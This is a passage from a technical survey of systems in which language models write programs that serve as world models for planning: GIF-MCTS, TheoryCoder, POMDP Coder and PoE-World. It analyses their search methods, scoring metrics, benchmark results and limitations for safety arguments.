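GIF-MCTS stands for "Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search". The tree search here explores programs instead of moves in a game. Each node holds a complete program, and the system reaches a new node by sending the language model one of three requests:

- **Generate.** The language model gets the opening lines of a program and writes the rest. The new node fixes two more lines, so deeper nodes leave less open.
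- **Improve.** It gets a whole program, one transition that the program predicts wrongly, and the right answer. It explains the mistake and rewrites the program.
- **Fix.** It gets a program that crashed, with the error message, and repairs it.

Ordinary software runs each new program on the recordings, and its transition accuracy becomes the value of the node. The search passes that value up to the node's ancestors, so it returns more often to openings that led to good programs. It chooses the next request by the highest value of

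$$v + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where *v* is the measured or estimated value, *N* is the number of visits to the parent program, and *n* is the number of times the search has already made the same kind of request from that parent. The second term keeps the search from making one kind of request over and over.

A program that crashes has an accuracy of zero, even if the only mistake is a missing import. The search would otherwise never return to it, so Dainese and colleagues temporarily give it a value of 0.99. This value falls with each failed fix and reaches zero after three failures.

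The fix request was the most useful. Without it, the average planning result on games with discrete actions fell from 0.83 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 matches a planner that uses the true simulator. Removing the improve request only lowered the result to 0.79, which is within the margin of error. With GPT-4 Turbo, the search reached the best program for these games through generate requests alone. Showing the language model its wrong predictions, which WorldCoder depends on, helped surprisingly little here. Dainese and colleagues suspect that language models were bad at critiquing their own code, and a stronger model might do better.

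### Eighteen environments

Dainese and colleagues built a benchmark for such methods from 18 environments in Gymnasium, a standard reinforcement learning library. Six have discrete actions: Blackjack, a cliff walk, a taxi game, and three classic control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other twelve have continuous actions, and most of them are simulated robots. The hardest is a humanoid with 17 motor controls and an observation of 376 numbers.

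The language model gets a description taken from the library's documentation and, in most cases, ten recordings, five of random actions and five of mediocre play. The original robot environments call a physics engine, but the generated program can't, so it has to approximate the physics.

Two numbers describe each program. One is transition accuracy, with partial credit in thirds as before. Dainese and colleagues measure it on the same recordings that guided the search, so it doesn't show how the program does on new data. The other is the normalised return, which measures how well a planner plays when it uses the program:

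$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{R_{\text{program}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

It is 0 for random play and 1 for a planner that uses the true simulator.

Dainese and colleagues compared GIF-MCTS with their own re-implementation of WorldCoder's repair method. Their version works from the fixed recordings and leaves out optimism and exploration, so the comparison covers only how the two systems search for programs.

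| Language model and queries | Method | Discrete: accuracy | Discrete: return | Continuous: accuracy | Continuous: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 50 | GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 | WorldCoder's repair | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 | GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 | WorldCoder's repair | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

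GIF-MCTS has the higher average in every comparison, though with GPT-4 Turbo its lead on discrete returns is well within the error. Results differ far more between discrete and continuous control than between methods. On ten of the twelve continuous tasks, planning with the generated programs earned less reward than a neural network trained on the same recordings with Conservative Q-Learning, an existing method.

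### When accuracy and return come apart

On average, the programs predict better than they support planning, partly because the two averages cover different games. For two of the discrete games, planning with the true simulator did no better than random play, so the normalised return is undefined and only the accuracy is included in the averages. On the other four games, GPT-4 Turbo's programs had an average accuracy of 0.98 and an average normalised return of 0.81.

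Dainese and colleagues attribute poor planning with accurate programs mostly to errors at the ends of episodes. Suppose the data contain 1,000 transitions, each worth one point, and the only rewards come on the five that end in success. A program that gets the reward and the end signal wrong on all five loses two thirds of a point on each and still scores 99.7 percent. A planner using that program never finds a reward, so it has no basis for choosing between plans.

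A program's accuracy can be a poor guide to its return. For the taxi game, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one program with GIF-MCTS and another with WorldCoder's repair method. Both had an accuracy of 0.99, but the GIF-MCTS program had a return of 0.87 and the other had a return of 0.67.

The pattern was clearer in a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game with a manual on which weapons beat which monsters. WorldCoder's repair method, given 50 queries to GPT-4 Turbo, produced a program with an accuracy of 0.64 and a return of −0.06, no better than random play. GIF-MCTS reached an accuracy of 0.71 and a return of 0.31 with 10 queries, and perfect scores on both with 50.

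Dainese and colleagues then repeated the perfect run with ten recordings that all ended in defeat. The new program still correctly predicted the reward for winning, because the description mentions it. A good description can make up for missing data, but the acceptance test on those recordings would not have detected an error in that reward.

Partial credit also inflates some scores, because a program can get every next state wrong and still have an accuracy of two thirds. Every program for the inverted pendulum, a pole that the agent has to keep upright, had an accuracy of 0.66, and the returns ranged from 0.00 to 0.14.

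Some programs instead have low accuracy but a good return. For a simulated robot arm called Reacher, Llama 3's program had an accuracy of 0.13 and a return of 0.93. A predicted position can differ from the recorded value, and so count as wrong, but still lead the planner to good actions.

A high return doesn't prove that the program captures anything about the environment, though. Ant is a four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, minus a penalty for effort. In the program that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for it, the next state is the old state plus random noise, regardless of the action. By default the program also fixes the robot's forward position at zero, so walking never earns a reward. Only the effort penalty depends on the action, so the best plan is to keep still.

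In the real simulator, a robot that stays still apparently keeps collecting the bonus for staying upright. Planning with GPT-4 Turbo's Ant program, which contains no physics, earned 897 points, compared with −33 for random actions and 1,305 for planning with the true simulator. This is a normalized return of 0.69. The program would be useless if the goal changed to reaching a particular spot.

The returns are also less certain than the averages suggest. Dainese and colleagues list raw rewards in their comparison with Conservative Q-Learning, and for a few games these don't match the normalised returns. GPT-4 Turbo's program for the pole on a cart has a normalised return of 0.99, but normalising the raw rewards gives 0.61. For Blackjack the two figures are 0.41 and −0.1. Each result averages only ten episodes, so separate runs may explain the difference.

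### Speed

The speed advantage is beyond doubt. Dainese and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo predict the next observation directly and timed it against the generated programs on ten recorded transitions:

| Environment | GPT-4 Turbo, per step | Program, per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2.2 s | 0.00005 s | 44,000 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 6.1 s | 0.0001 s | 61,000 |
| Humanoid | 146.7 s | 0.0001 s | about 1.5 million |

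None of GPT-4 Turbo's direct predictions were accurate, while the program for the pole on a cart reproduced every recorded transition. The humanoid program was fast but nearly useless, with a return of 0.01. Planning is still only feasible when predictions are fast. For continuous tasks, the planner tries 1,000 plans of 100 steps each and repeats this 20 times, which requires two million predictions. At GPT-4 Turbo's 2.2 seconds per prediction, these would take about 50 days.

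Dainese and colleagues recommend that a human expert always check the generated code before anyone uses it. The Ant program shows why a good planning result can't replace that check.

### TheoryCoder

TheoryCoder, a 2025 system by Ahmed and colleagues, makes planning easier by splitting the world model into two levels. People write the upper level by hand, as abstract actions such as "push a box into a hole", each with its conditions and effects. GPT-4o writes the lower level, a Python transition function that predicts what each key press does. One planner finds a sequence of abstract actions, and another searches the Python model for key presses that achieve each of them. On one Sokoban level, this cut planning time from 150 seconds to 0.4 seconds. Across four sets of puzzles, TheoryCoder needed 11 queries to its language model, while o1, a stronger OpenAI model that planned directly, used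 132 and failed many levels. Much of this improvement comes from the hand-written level, however. The Sokoban abstraction works only because Ahmed and colleagues added a condition that no other box may end up stuck, and they acknowledge that writing such abstractions is tedious and that people may disagree about the right ones. Like WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, TheoryCoder also assumes a deterministic world.

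## POMDP Coder, which models noise and hidden state

Robots rarely work in a deterministic world or see its whole state. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes POMDP Coder, a system for problems with both noise and hidden state. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Tang and Ellis, two of WorldCoder's three authors, also worked on POMDP Coder, which the team presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025.

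### Four programs and a belief

The language model writes four short programs in Pyro, a probabilistic language built on Python:

- The initial-state program draws a state in which an episode might begin.
- The transition program draws the next state, given a state and an action.
- The observation program draws what the agent perceives after an action.
- The reward program scores the step and reports whether the episode has ended.

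A standard example is the tiger problem. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent can open a door, or it can listen, and a sound comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. With the `flip` function from the sticking lock, the observation program looks like this:

```python
def observe(tiger_side, action):
    if action != "listen":
        return None
    return tiger_side if flip(0.85) else opposite(tiger_side)
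```

The agent never sees `tiger_side`, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

POMDP Coder approximates this calculation with a particle filter. Each particle is a complete guess at the hidden state. The filter runs the transition and observation programs on every particle and keeps those whose simulated observation matches the real one. In the tiger problem it starts with 50 particles, about 25 for each door. After a sound from the left, about 21 of the "left" particles and about 4 of the "right" ones survive, so the belief in "left" is close to 0.85. If the programs give the real observation a probability of zero, no particle survives, and the agent has no belief to plan with.

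The planner searches through sequences of actions and the beliefs they might lead to. Each step changes the running cost *g* as follows:

$$g' = g - \hat r - \lambda \log \hat p + \alpha \hat h + c(a)$$

Here *r̂* is the expected reward, *p̂* the probability of the assumed observation, *ĥ* the entropy (the spread) of the resulting belief, and *c(a)* a small penalty for acting. The search can assume a convenient observation, but the λ term penalises improbable ones. A positive α favours actions that narrow the belief. Curtis and colleagues set α to 0 in the simulated tasks and to 1 on the robot. The agent carries out the first action of the plan with the lowest total penalty, updates its belief and plans again.

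### What coverage measures

The language model starts from ten demonstrations by people, a description of the task, and Python classes that define the states, actions and observations. A refinement loop then repairs each of the four programs separately. Its training signal is coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which the program gives a probability above zero:

$$\text{coverage}(P_\theta, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbf{1}\big[P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) > 0\big]$$

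For the transition program, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a recorded state and action, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the state that followed. A deterministic program has only one possible output for each input, so its coverage equals its transition accuracy. If the program makes random choices, coverage only requires that it could produce the recorded outcome.

Pyro has no general way to check whether a program could ever produce a given outcome, so POMDP Coder estimates coverage by running the program repeatedly and counting any outcome that never appears as a failure. This makes the test a little stricter than the formula. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 fails to appear in 1,000 runs about 37 percent of the time. A correct program can therefore fail the test, and one easy way to make it pass is to make the rare event more common than it really is.

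The repair prompt shows up to five inputs on which the program failed. For each input, it lists recorded outcomes that were impossible under the program next to outcomes that the program produced. It also includes an instruction to write ranges instead of listing specific positions. The system holds out some demonstrations and, like WorldCoder, uses Thompson sampling to choose which program to repair. It stops at full coverage or after 25 repairs.

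Curtis and colleagues also tried measures of the distance between the program's distribution and the recorded one. They found these more prone to overfitting, and harder for a language model to interpret than a plain verdict of possible or impossible. Overfitting could arise, for example, when a key lies in a different place in each of ten demonstrations. The recorded distribution gives each of those places a probability of 10 percent and every other place zero, so the closest match is a program that lists the ten places. The correct program, which lets the key lie anywhere in the room, scores worse on distance. The two programs tie on coverage, and the correct one then does better on held-out demonstrations.

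### Two tiger programs with the same score

Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left twice. With the correct program, its belief that the tiger is there becomes

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97$$

If the language model had written 0.6 instead of 0.85, the same two sounds would give a probability of 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. Both programs can produce correct and misleading sounds, so they have the same support. The acceptance test can't distinguish them because both can score full coverage on the same recordings.

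The listening accuracy written in the program affects how well the agent acts. Suppose a simple agent opens the other door once it is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is. With an accuracy of 0.85 in its program, it listens 2.7 times on average and meets the tiger in 3 percent of episodes. With 0.6 it listens 8.6 times, which is slow but very safe. With 0.95 it does worse, because it opens a door after a single sound. The program then predicts a 5 percent chance of meeting the tiger, but the actual rate is 15 percent.

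The recordings often contain enough information to find the error. If 17 of 20 recorded sounds were correct, that record is about 20 times as probable under an accuracy of 0.85 as under 0.6. A score based on probabilities, like the one RefineStat uses, would reflect this difference, but coverage ignores it. Very short recordings can mislead in another way. Ten sounds are all correct about 20 percent of the time. A program in which hearing never fails then has full coverage, and an agent that uses it is certain after one sound.

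Coverage also never falls when a program allows more outcomes. A program that gives every possible outcome some probability gets a perfect score under the formula, and only the limited number of samples can lower its score in practice. Curtis and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposed overly broad distributions, which they attribute to the metric. In their experience, the agent could still solve the task, but less efficiently. They suggest fitting each program's hidden variables to the data as a remedy.

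A program that allows more outcomes than the world does can still be useful for a safety argument. To show that a harm can't happen, the program must include everything the world can do, and extra outcomes only cause false alarms. But it can't show that a harm is rare unless its probabilities are also right, and including every possible outcome is no evidence that they are.

### Grid worlds and lava

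Curtis and colleagues tested POMDP Coder on the tiger problem, on Rock Sample (a classic problem in which a robot uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect) and on five Minigrid tasks in which the agent has to reach a green square. They modified the Minigrid tasks so that the language model could not simply recall them from its training.

The best possible result came from an "oracle", the same planner with hand-written models that match the environment exactly. There were three other baselines besides random actions and the system's own ablations, or cut-down versions:

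- A language model that picked each action directly did well on Rock Sample. On other tasks it often got stuck in loops and kept walking into obstacles, although its prompt contained examples of collisions.
- Behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated action for each known state, had nothing to copy in most new episodes. Many tasks have orders of magnitude more starting states than the demonstrations contain.
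- A tabular model, which estimates probabilities by counting recorded transitions, failed for the same reason.

POMDP Coder matched or beat all of these on every task, over five separate learning runs with ten episodes each. The rules in its programs also apply to squares that no demonstration visited.

One ablation removed the demonstrations, so POMDP Coder learned only from its own experience. In the task with a locked door, it rarely happened to use the key, so its program never included what the key does. WorldCoder's optimism constraint addresses this problem, but POMDP Coder has no equivalent.

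The other version learned only from the demonstrations. In the lava task, it walked into the lava because its programs didn't include the fact that lava kills. The table shows coverage before the agent has acted for itself, with the training figure first and the held-out figure second.

| Task | Transition | Reward | Observation | Initial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
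| Goal in a random corner | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Lava | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.56 |
| Several rooms | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Key and locked door | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.24 |

The transition and reward programs for lava passed perfectly, even on held-out demonstrations. Holding these out didn't help because they came from the same collection as the rest. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) later pointed out in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* that the original demonstrations were all successes, so they may never have shown anyone stepping into lava. They reran POMDP Coder with both successful and failed episodes and found that this mixture improved results in some environments.

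The full system learns about lava by dying in it during its own episodes. During this stage, the language model rewrote the reward program more often for lava than for any other task. Learning this way is acceptable in a grid world, but a safety case can't rely on the system learning a missing rule from its first accident.

On the locked-door task, the initial-state programs covered 88 percent of the training starts but only 24 percent of the held-out ones. This gap suggests that the programs had overfitted to the starts in the prompt, since too few samples would have lowered both figures about equally.

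### A robot looking for an apple

Curtis and colleagues also ran the system on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with a camera on its arm. The robot had to find an apple and pick it up. In a small room, the apple was always on one of three drawer cabinets. In a large lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture, it was always on one of five round tables. For each task, a person used a keyboard to steer the robot through ten demonstrations.

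The useful part of the learned model was the initial-state program. From ten examples, the language model wrote a rule that the apple lies on a certain class of furniture, which left far fewer places to search. For comparison, the researchers hand-coded a belief that the apple was equally likely to be anywhere in the search space. With that belief, the robot succeeded in all ten runs in the small room, with an average discounted reward of 0.68, and in eight of ten runs in the lobby, with an average of 0.40. A success after *n* steps earns 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, so these averages correspond to roughly 19 steps in the small room and 34 steps in the successful lobby runs.

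Curtis and colleagues report that POMDP Coder searched more efficiently and accurately than the baselines. Searching with the uniform belief never failed in the small room, so a better model could only save time there.

The test also favoured the learned rule, because the researchers placed the apple by the same rule in the test as in the demonstrations. If somebody leaves the apple on a chair, a program that allows only tables gives the true state a probability of zero. A search from the uniform belief is slower but still includes the chair. Both the program and the uniform belief would have perfect coverage on the ten demonstrations.

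### What POMDP Coder needs from people

Besides demonstrations, POMDP Coder needs the hidden states to be revealed after each episode, so that it can check the four programs one at a time against known states. A simulator can provide these states directly. Curtis and colleagues say that elsewhere, someone has to label them, the robot has to explore the whole scene afterwards, or external cameras have to record the scene. The apple was an easy case because its position was the only unknown, and a successful search reveals it.

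Six and colleagues tested how much seeing the hidden states helps by comparing POMDP Coder with their own system, Pinductor, which learns without seeing them. DeepMind's simulators for card games can also learn this way. When both systems used the same newer language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, they got similar results on most tasks. On a block-stacking puzzle, though, POMDP Coder won every episode and Pinductor won 60 percent. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to a rule about what the gripper does at the end of the row, which the demonstrations left unclear.

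Pinductor also replaces coverage with a graded score. It compares each predicted observation with the real one and gives the particle a weight of exp(−*d*/κ), where *d* is the distance between the two observations. The researchers write the distance measure and choose κ, which sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Six and colleagues note that the score is not the marginal likelihood, so a good score doesn't establish that a number like 0.85 is right either.

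People also have to design the representation of the state. If the class for the tiger problem had no field for the tiger's location, the language model could not add one during repair, because the prompt forbids it to create or rewrite classes. The particle filter also works poorly with very large state spaces. In the rerun by Six and colleagues, even the true models failed on the harder versions of Minesweeper with the same kind of filter and planner.

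All the states and actions in POMDP Coder's experiments are discrete. In preliminary runs, Six and colleagues tried both systems on the pole-on-a-cart task, where positions and speeds are continuous, and both did poorly. Some of the programs contained sensible equations of motion, and the difficulty seemed to be finding the right values for their constants.

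## PoE-World, which combines many small programs

Atari games are harder to model in code than grid worlds. Characters move several pixels at a time, jumps follow arcs, and the next frame can depend on how long the player has been falling, which the current frame doesn't show. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write hundreds of small programs that act as rules for such games, then uses numerical optimisation to decide how much each one counts. The name refers to a "product of programmatic experts", in which each program is an expert.

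### Why a single program failed

In their conference slides, Piriyakulkij and colleagues attribute the failure of single programs partly to scoring. The usual score counts only exact predictions, so a program that places the player correctly but an enemy one pixel off scores zero for that frame. The number of possible programs also grows exponentially with their length, and long programs are hard to repair.

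The PoE-World paper compares PoE-World with WorldCoder on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over a rolling skull to reach a key. Each method had a language model budget of $20 per run. WorldCoder produced programs of fewer than 100 lines, and PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines.

### From a rule to a distribution

The language model, GPT-4o, reads a short stretch of play as text: which objects touch, which button the player pressed, and what changed. One kind of prompt asks for four possible reasons for the change, and a later prompt turns each reason into a Python function. Here is one of the resulting rules for Montezuma's Revenge, in outline:

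```python
def jump(objects, action):
    for player in objects.of_type("player"):
        for platform in objects.of_type("platform"):
            if action == "FIRE" and player.touches(platform):
                player.velocity_y = -6      # six pixels upward
```

The rule is deterministic and covers only one attribute of one kind of object. PoE-World's software turns it into a probability distribution. The value that the rule sets gets most of the probability, and the other values share the rest. Attributes that the rule doesn't set get a uniform distribution, and so do all attributes when the rule's condition is false. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that asking language models for deterministic rules and converting them this way worked much better than asking for probabilistic programs, presumably because the models have seen far more ordinary Python.

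The system then multiplies the distributions together. For one attribute *f* of the next observation *o′*, such as the player's horizontal velocity, the prediction is

$$p(o'_f \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z_f}\prod_i p_i(o'_f \mid h)^{\theta_i}$$

Here *h* is the history of observations and actions, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the distribution from rule *i*, and θ<sub>*i*</sub> is that rule's weight. *Z<sub>f</sub>* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

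Suppose the horizontal velocity can only be −2, 0 or +2, and the player presses right while touching a wall. One rule, with weight 1, sets the velocity to +2 when the player presses right. Another, with weight 2, sets it to 0 when the player touches a wall.

| Velocity | "Right" rule | "Wall" rule | Product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125 | 0.3% |
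| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 × 0.90² = 0.0405 | 94.5% |
| +2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.00225 | 5.2% |

With equal weights, velocities of 0 and +2 would tie at 49 percent each. When the player is away from the wall, the wall rule gives each velocity a probability of one third. This multiplies every row by the same number, so it cancels out, and the player moves right with a probability of 90 percent.

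PoE-World handles partial observability by letting rules use the history, for instance to count how long the player has been falling. A shared hidden variable would also work, but adding one would require revising every rule that uses the state.

To keep the calculation manageable, PoE-World treats the attributes as independent given the history. As a result, it assigns probability to some outcomes that never happen. For example, if a character either jumps to the right or stands still, with equal probability, the model gives a 25 percent chance to a jump straight up and 25 percent to a slide along the ground.

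### Fitting weights and removing rules

The weights are the values that make the recorded play most probable, less a penalty on their total size:

$$\max_\theta \;\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t) \;-\; \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

Fitting the weights is a small problem for a standard optimiser because each rule has only one. PoE-World then deletes every rule with a weight below 0.01. At that weight, the wall rule in the example would change the odds between 0 and +2 by only 3 percent. The system repeats the whole procedure whenever the agent collects new data.

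A language model can therefore propose several rival explanations, and the data determine which are kept. The researchers' prompt gives the example of a player who touches both a ladder and an unidentified object and starts to climb. One possible rule is that touching the ladder causes climbing, and another is that touching the other object does. If the player later touches only one of them, the weights can separate the two rules. If the objects always appear together in the recordings, both rules can remain, and the world model may wrongly predict climbing in a new level where there is no ladder.

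The penalty also disfavors rules for rare events. It depends only on a rule's weight, but a rule that explains two frames improves the fit much less than one that explains two hundred.

### Hard constraints

Some rules describe several steps at once. One published rule for a jump to the right sets the vertical velocity to −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 over seven steps. These velocities add up to zero, so the player lands at the same height it jumped from. If the next platform is two pixels higher, the rule leaves the player's feet inside that platform.

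PoE-World removes such results with hard constraints, which are also short programs from the language model. They multiply the prediction by either 1 or 0:

$$p(o' \mid h) \propto \prod_i p_i(o' \mid h)^{\theta_i} \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[c_1(o') \lor c_2(o') \lor \dots\big]$$

The system discards a constraint if the recordings contradict it or if it explains less than 1 percent of them. Pong needed no constraints. For Montezuma's Revenge, the system kept four: the player's feet are level with the top of a platform, the feet are level with the top of a conveyor belt, the player's body is centred on a rope, or the body is centred on a ladder. An observation only has to satisfy one of them, because a player climbing down a ladder can overlap the platform at the top of the ladder.

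### Scores on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

For both Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World and WorldCoder received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play. The demonstrations showed how things move and interact but not how to win, and the player in the Montezuma's Revenge demonstration never scored. The agents could then take at most 3,000 steps of their own. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also built altered versions of both games, for which they provided no new demonstrations. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents, and Montezuma's Revenge has more skulls and ladders on a new map.

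A Pong game ends at 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent scores only if it gets the key.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
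| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World does best with little data but still loses at Pong, by about 21 to 9. PPO overtakes it after more than a million steps, and after 20 million PPO wins at Pong by about 21 to 4. Practising inside the world model before playing the real game also cut the number of real steps PPO needed to beat random play from a million to 200,000.

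PPO's failure to score on Montezuma's Revenge is weaker evidence for world models than it may seem. PPO gets no reward to learn from until it reaches the key, which takes at least 100 actions, whereas PoE-World's planner has a specific object to touch as its goal. The planner looks for short routes between objects inside the world model, joins them into a path to the goal, and uses the distance to the target to guide its search. The comparison with WorldCoder is fairer because the researchers gave WorldCoder the same planner.

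### Five successes in nine tries

Despite its score of 100, PoE-World reached the key in only five of nine tries on the original map and four of nine on the altered one. The planner makes some random choices, so it can succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same world model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times on each initial world model and counted these runs as part of training. The nine tries are presumably three runs on each of three world models, with the table showing the best run for each. Averaging all nine tries would give scores of about 56 on the original map and 44 on the altered one.

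Without hard constraints, the planner succeeded in two of nine tries on each map. With so few tries, chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large for the constraints about one time in six on the original map. Transition accuracy was almost the same without the constraints (30 percent) as with them (31 percent). The researchers suspect that the constraints turn useless predictions into ones that are still wrong but good enough for planning.

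PoE-World correctly predicted 31 percent of whole next observations on 1,000 frames of random play in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder. When each attribute of the moving objects was scored separately, PoE-World got 76 percent right and WorldCoder got 58 percent. The scores for whole observations are lower because every attribute must be right at once. If errors are independent, four attributes that are each right 76 percent of the time are all right about a third of the time. At that rate, a 100-step plan will almost certainly contain errors, so the agent keeps comparing its plan with the real game and replans when the plan stops working.

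### Flying players and invented bullets

The WorldCoder program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the map, because it lacked the rules that tie movement to platforms and ladders. In such a model, the shortest route to the key can run straight through the air. The program also gave the player bullets, which the game doesn't have. The language model may have added them because the game's jump button is called "FIRE".

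WorldCoder's bullet rule is an invented rule, meaning that it matches nothing in the real environment. Language models are trained on text about thousands of games, so the rules they invent tend to be plausible. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that WorldCoder kept the bullets because it can't reduce the influence of one faulty part of a program. In PoE-World, a bullet rule that applied during the demonstration would make wrong predictions and lose weight. If the rule never applied, the penalty would still push its weight towards zero, since it would explain nothing in the demonstration.

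PoE-World drops rules that have no effect on how well the model fits the demonstration. This removes baseless inventions, but it can also remove true rules. If the demonstration never shows the skull killing the player, a correct rule about skulls has no effect on the fit and disappears. WorldCoder's optimism constraint tends to do the opposite and encourages rules that nobody has observed.

When PoE-World errs, it typically over-approximates the set of possible futures, so its prediction usually includes the real outcome alongside others that can't happen. In a case where the player falls, WorldCoder's deterministic program predicts only that the player flies, so it gives the real outcome no probability.

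A safety argument can tolerate some false alarms from such extra outcomes, but PoE-World would produce too many. Each rule leaves some probability on every value, so before the hard constraints apply, the support includes a skull that suddenly changes direction and a player who dies for no reason. A check for possible harm would find it almost everywhere. Ignoring outcomes below some probability would help, but the result would then depend on noise that the software added. The hard constraints narrow the support, but they come from less than a minute of play, and a wrong one could remove an outcome that really happens.

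### Later tests

Piriyakulkij and colleagues argued that writing a single program is intractable even for Atari. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a newer language model, Qwen3-Coder, write one program for Montezuma's Revenge in a single pass. They held each action for eight frames and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the player's position to the exact pixel. The single program was correct 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for PoE-World.

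That is their most extreme comparison. When four other language models chose the actions, PoE-World was right 7 to 13 percent of the time, and the single program 0 to 66 percent. PoE-World was also more accurate on random states of another game, Alien. The single program had extra help from a file describing the game, including the coordinates of the walls. Without that file, its accuracy over one step fell from 46 to 24 percent. So a single program can work on Atari to some extent, at least when a newer model writes it and is given a map.

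Better predictions didn't lead to better play in the main comparison. The agent reached five of eight subgoals with either world model, and also when it could look ahead in the real game, so its own choices must have been the limit. Dong and colleagues used their own planner throughout because PoE-World's didn't finish within eight hours on their setup. The original PoE-World experiments sometimes used about 100 processors for planning, and most runs finished within a day.

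Playing well may not require a world model. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program that chooses actions directly, and improve it after each game. On Pong, the program scored +18 after seven queries and 25,312 steps, while PoE-World scored −17 in the same comparison. The decisive revision aimed the paddle at where the ball would be five steps later. Ahmed and colleagues note that small errors in a written world model build up over a long simulation. Their controller avoids this problem, but it can't predict what would happen if someone else acted differently, which is the kind of question that comes up in a safety argument.

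In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) kept the weighted product but gave each rule an explicit condition, so that only the relevant rules contribute to a prediction. They tested whether a model ranks the true next state above several impossible ones in a survival game called Crafter. Their method did so 18.7 percent of the time. The same rules scored 10.8 percent with PoE-World's way of fitting weights, which was worse than the 13.0 percent they scored without any fitting. They say that irrelevant rules in PoE-World add noise through their uniform predictions. But a uniform distribution cancels out in PoE-World's formula, so the poor result probably has another cause.

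PoE-World's first author has since moved to predictions over longer periods. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts the result of a whole skill, such as going to a particular ladder. The agent uses its world model to choose what to practise, then gradually stops relying on it, because learning from a model is sensitive to the model's errors.

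### Reading 4,000 lines of weighted rules

Each rule in PoE-World is about a dozen lines long and easy to understand. A reader can also explain any prediction exactly. When the player pushes against the wall in the example above, the wall rule multiplies the odds of stopping by 18², or 324, and the other rule divides them by 18, so the odds are 18 to 1 that the player stops.

General statements are harder to verify. In the small grid with the locked door, one line keeps the agent out of the walls, and a reader can see that nothing overrides it. In PoE-World, other rules can outweigh the wall rule. Suppose the player also stands on a conveyor belt, and a rule with a weight of 2 sets the velocity there to +2. The odds are then 18 to 1 that the player moves into the wall, even though the wall rule is unchanged. To show that the player never moves into a wall, a reader would have to consider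 every combination of rules that can apply at once.

Many rules also contain numbers that are hard to judge by reading. In the published examples, the test for whether two objects touch has a parameter for how much they must overlap, which is 0.3 in one rule, 0.6 in another and 1.0 in a third. Only measurements from the game can show whether those values are right. People can still read the 4,000 lines of weighted rules as a list of claims about the game, and could find an invented bullet in them, regardless of how well they review code in general. It is much harder to work out the complete model's behaviour by reading, and doing so probably requires software that works through the combinations of rules.

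### An object detector patched by hand

The rules refer to objects such as players, ladders and skulls, which PoE-World finds using OCAtari, a tool that extracts each object's position and size from the game's memory. OCAtari missed some objects and gave others the wrong outline, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected its output by hand for each game. They say this made it infeasible to test the full set of Atari games, so they chose two.

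Neural predictors that work on pixels don't need a list of objects, but the PoE-World paper notes that one of them still let players walk through walls after training on almost 100 hours of recorded play.

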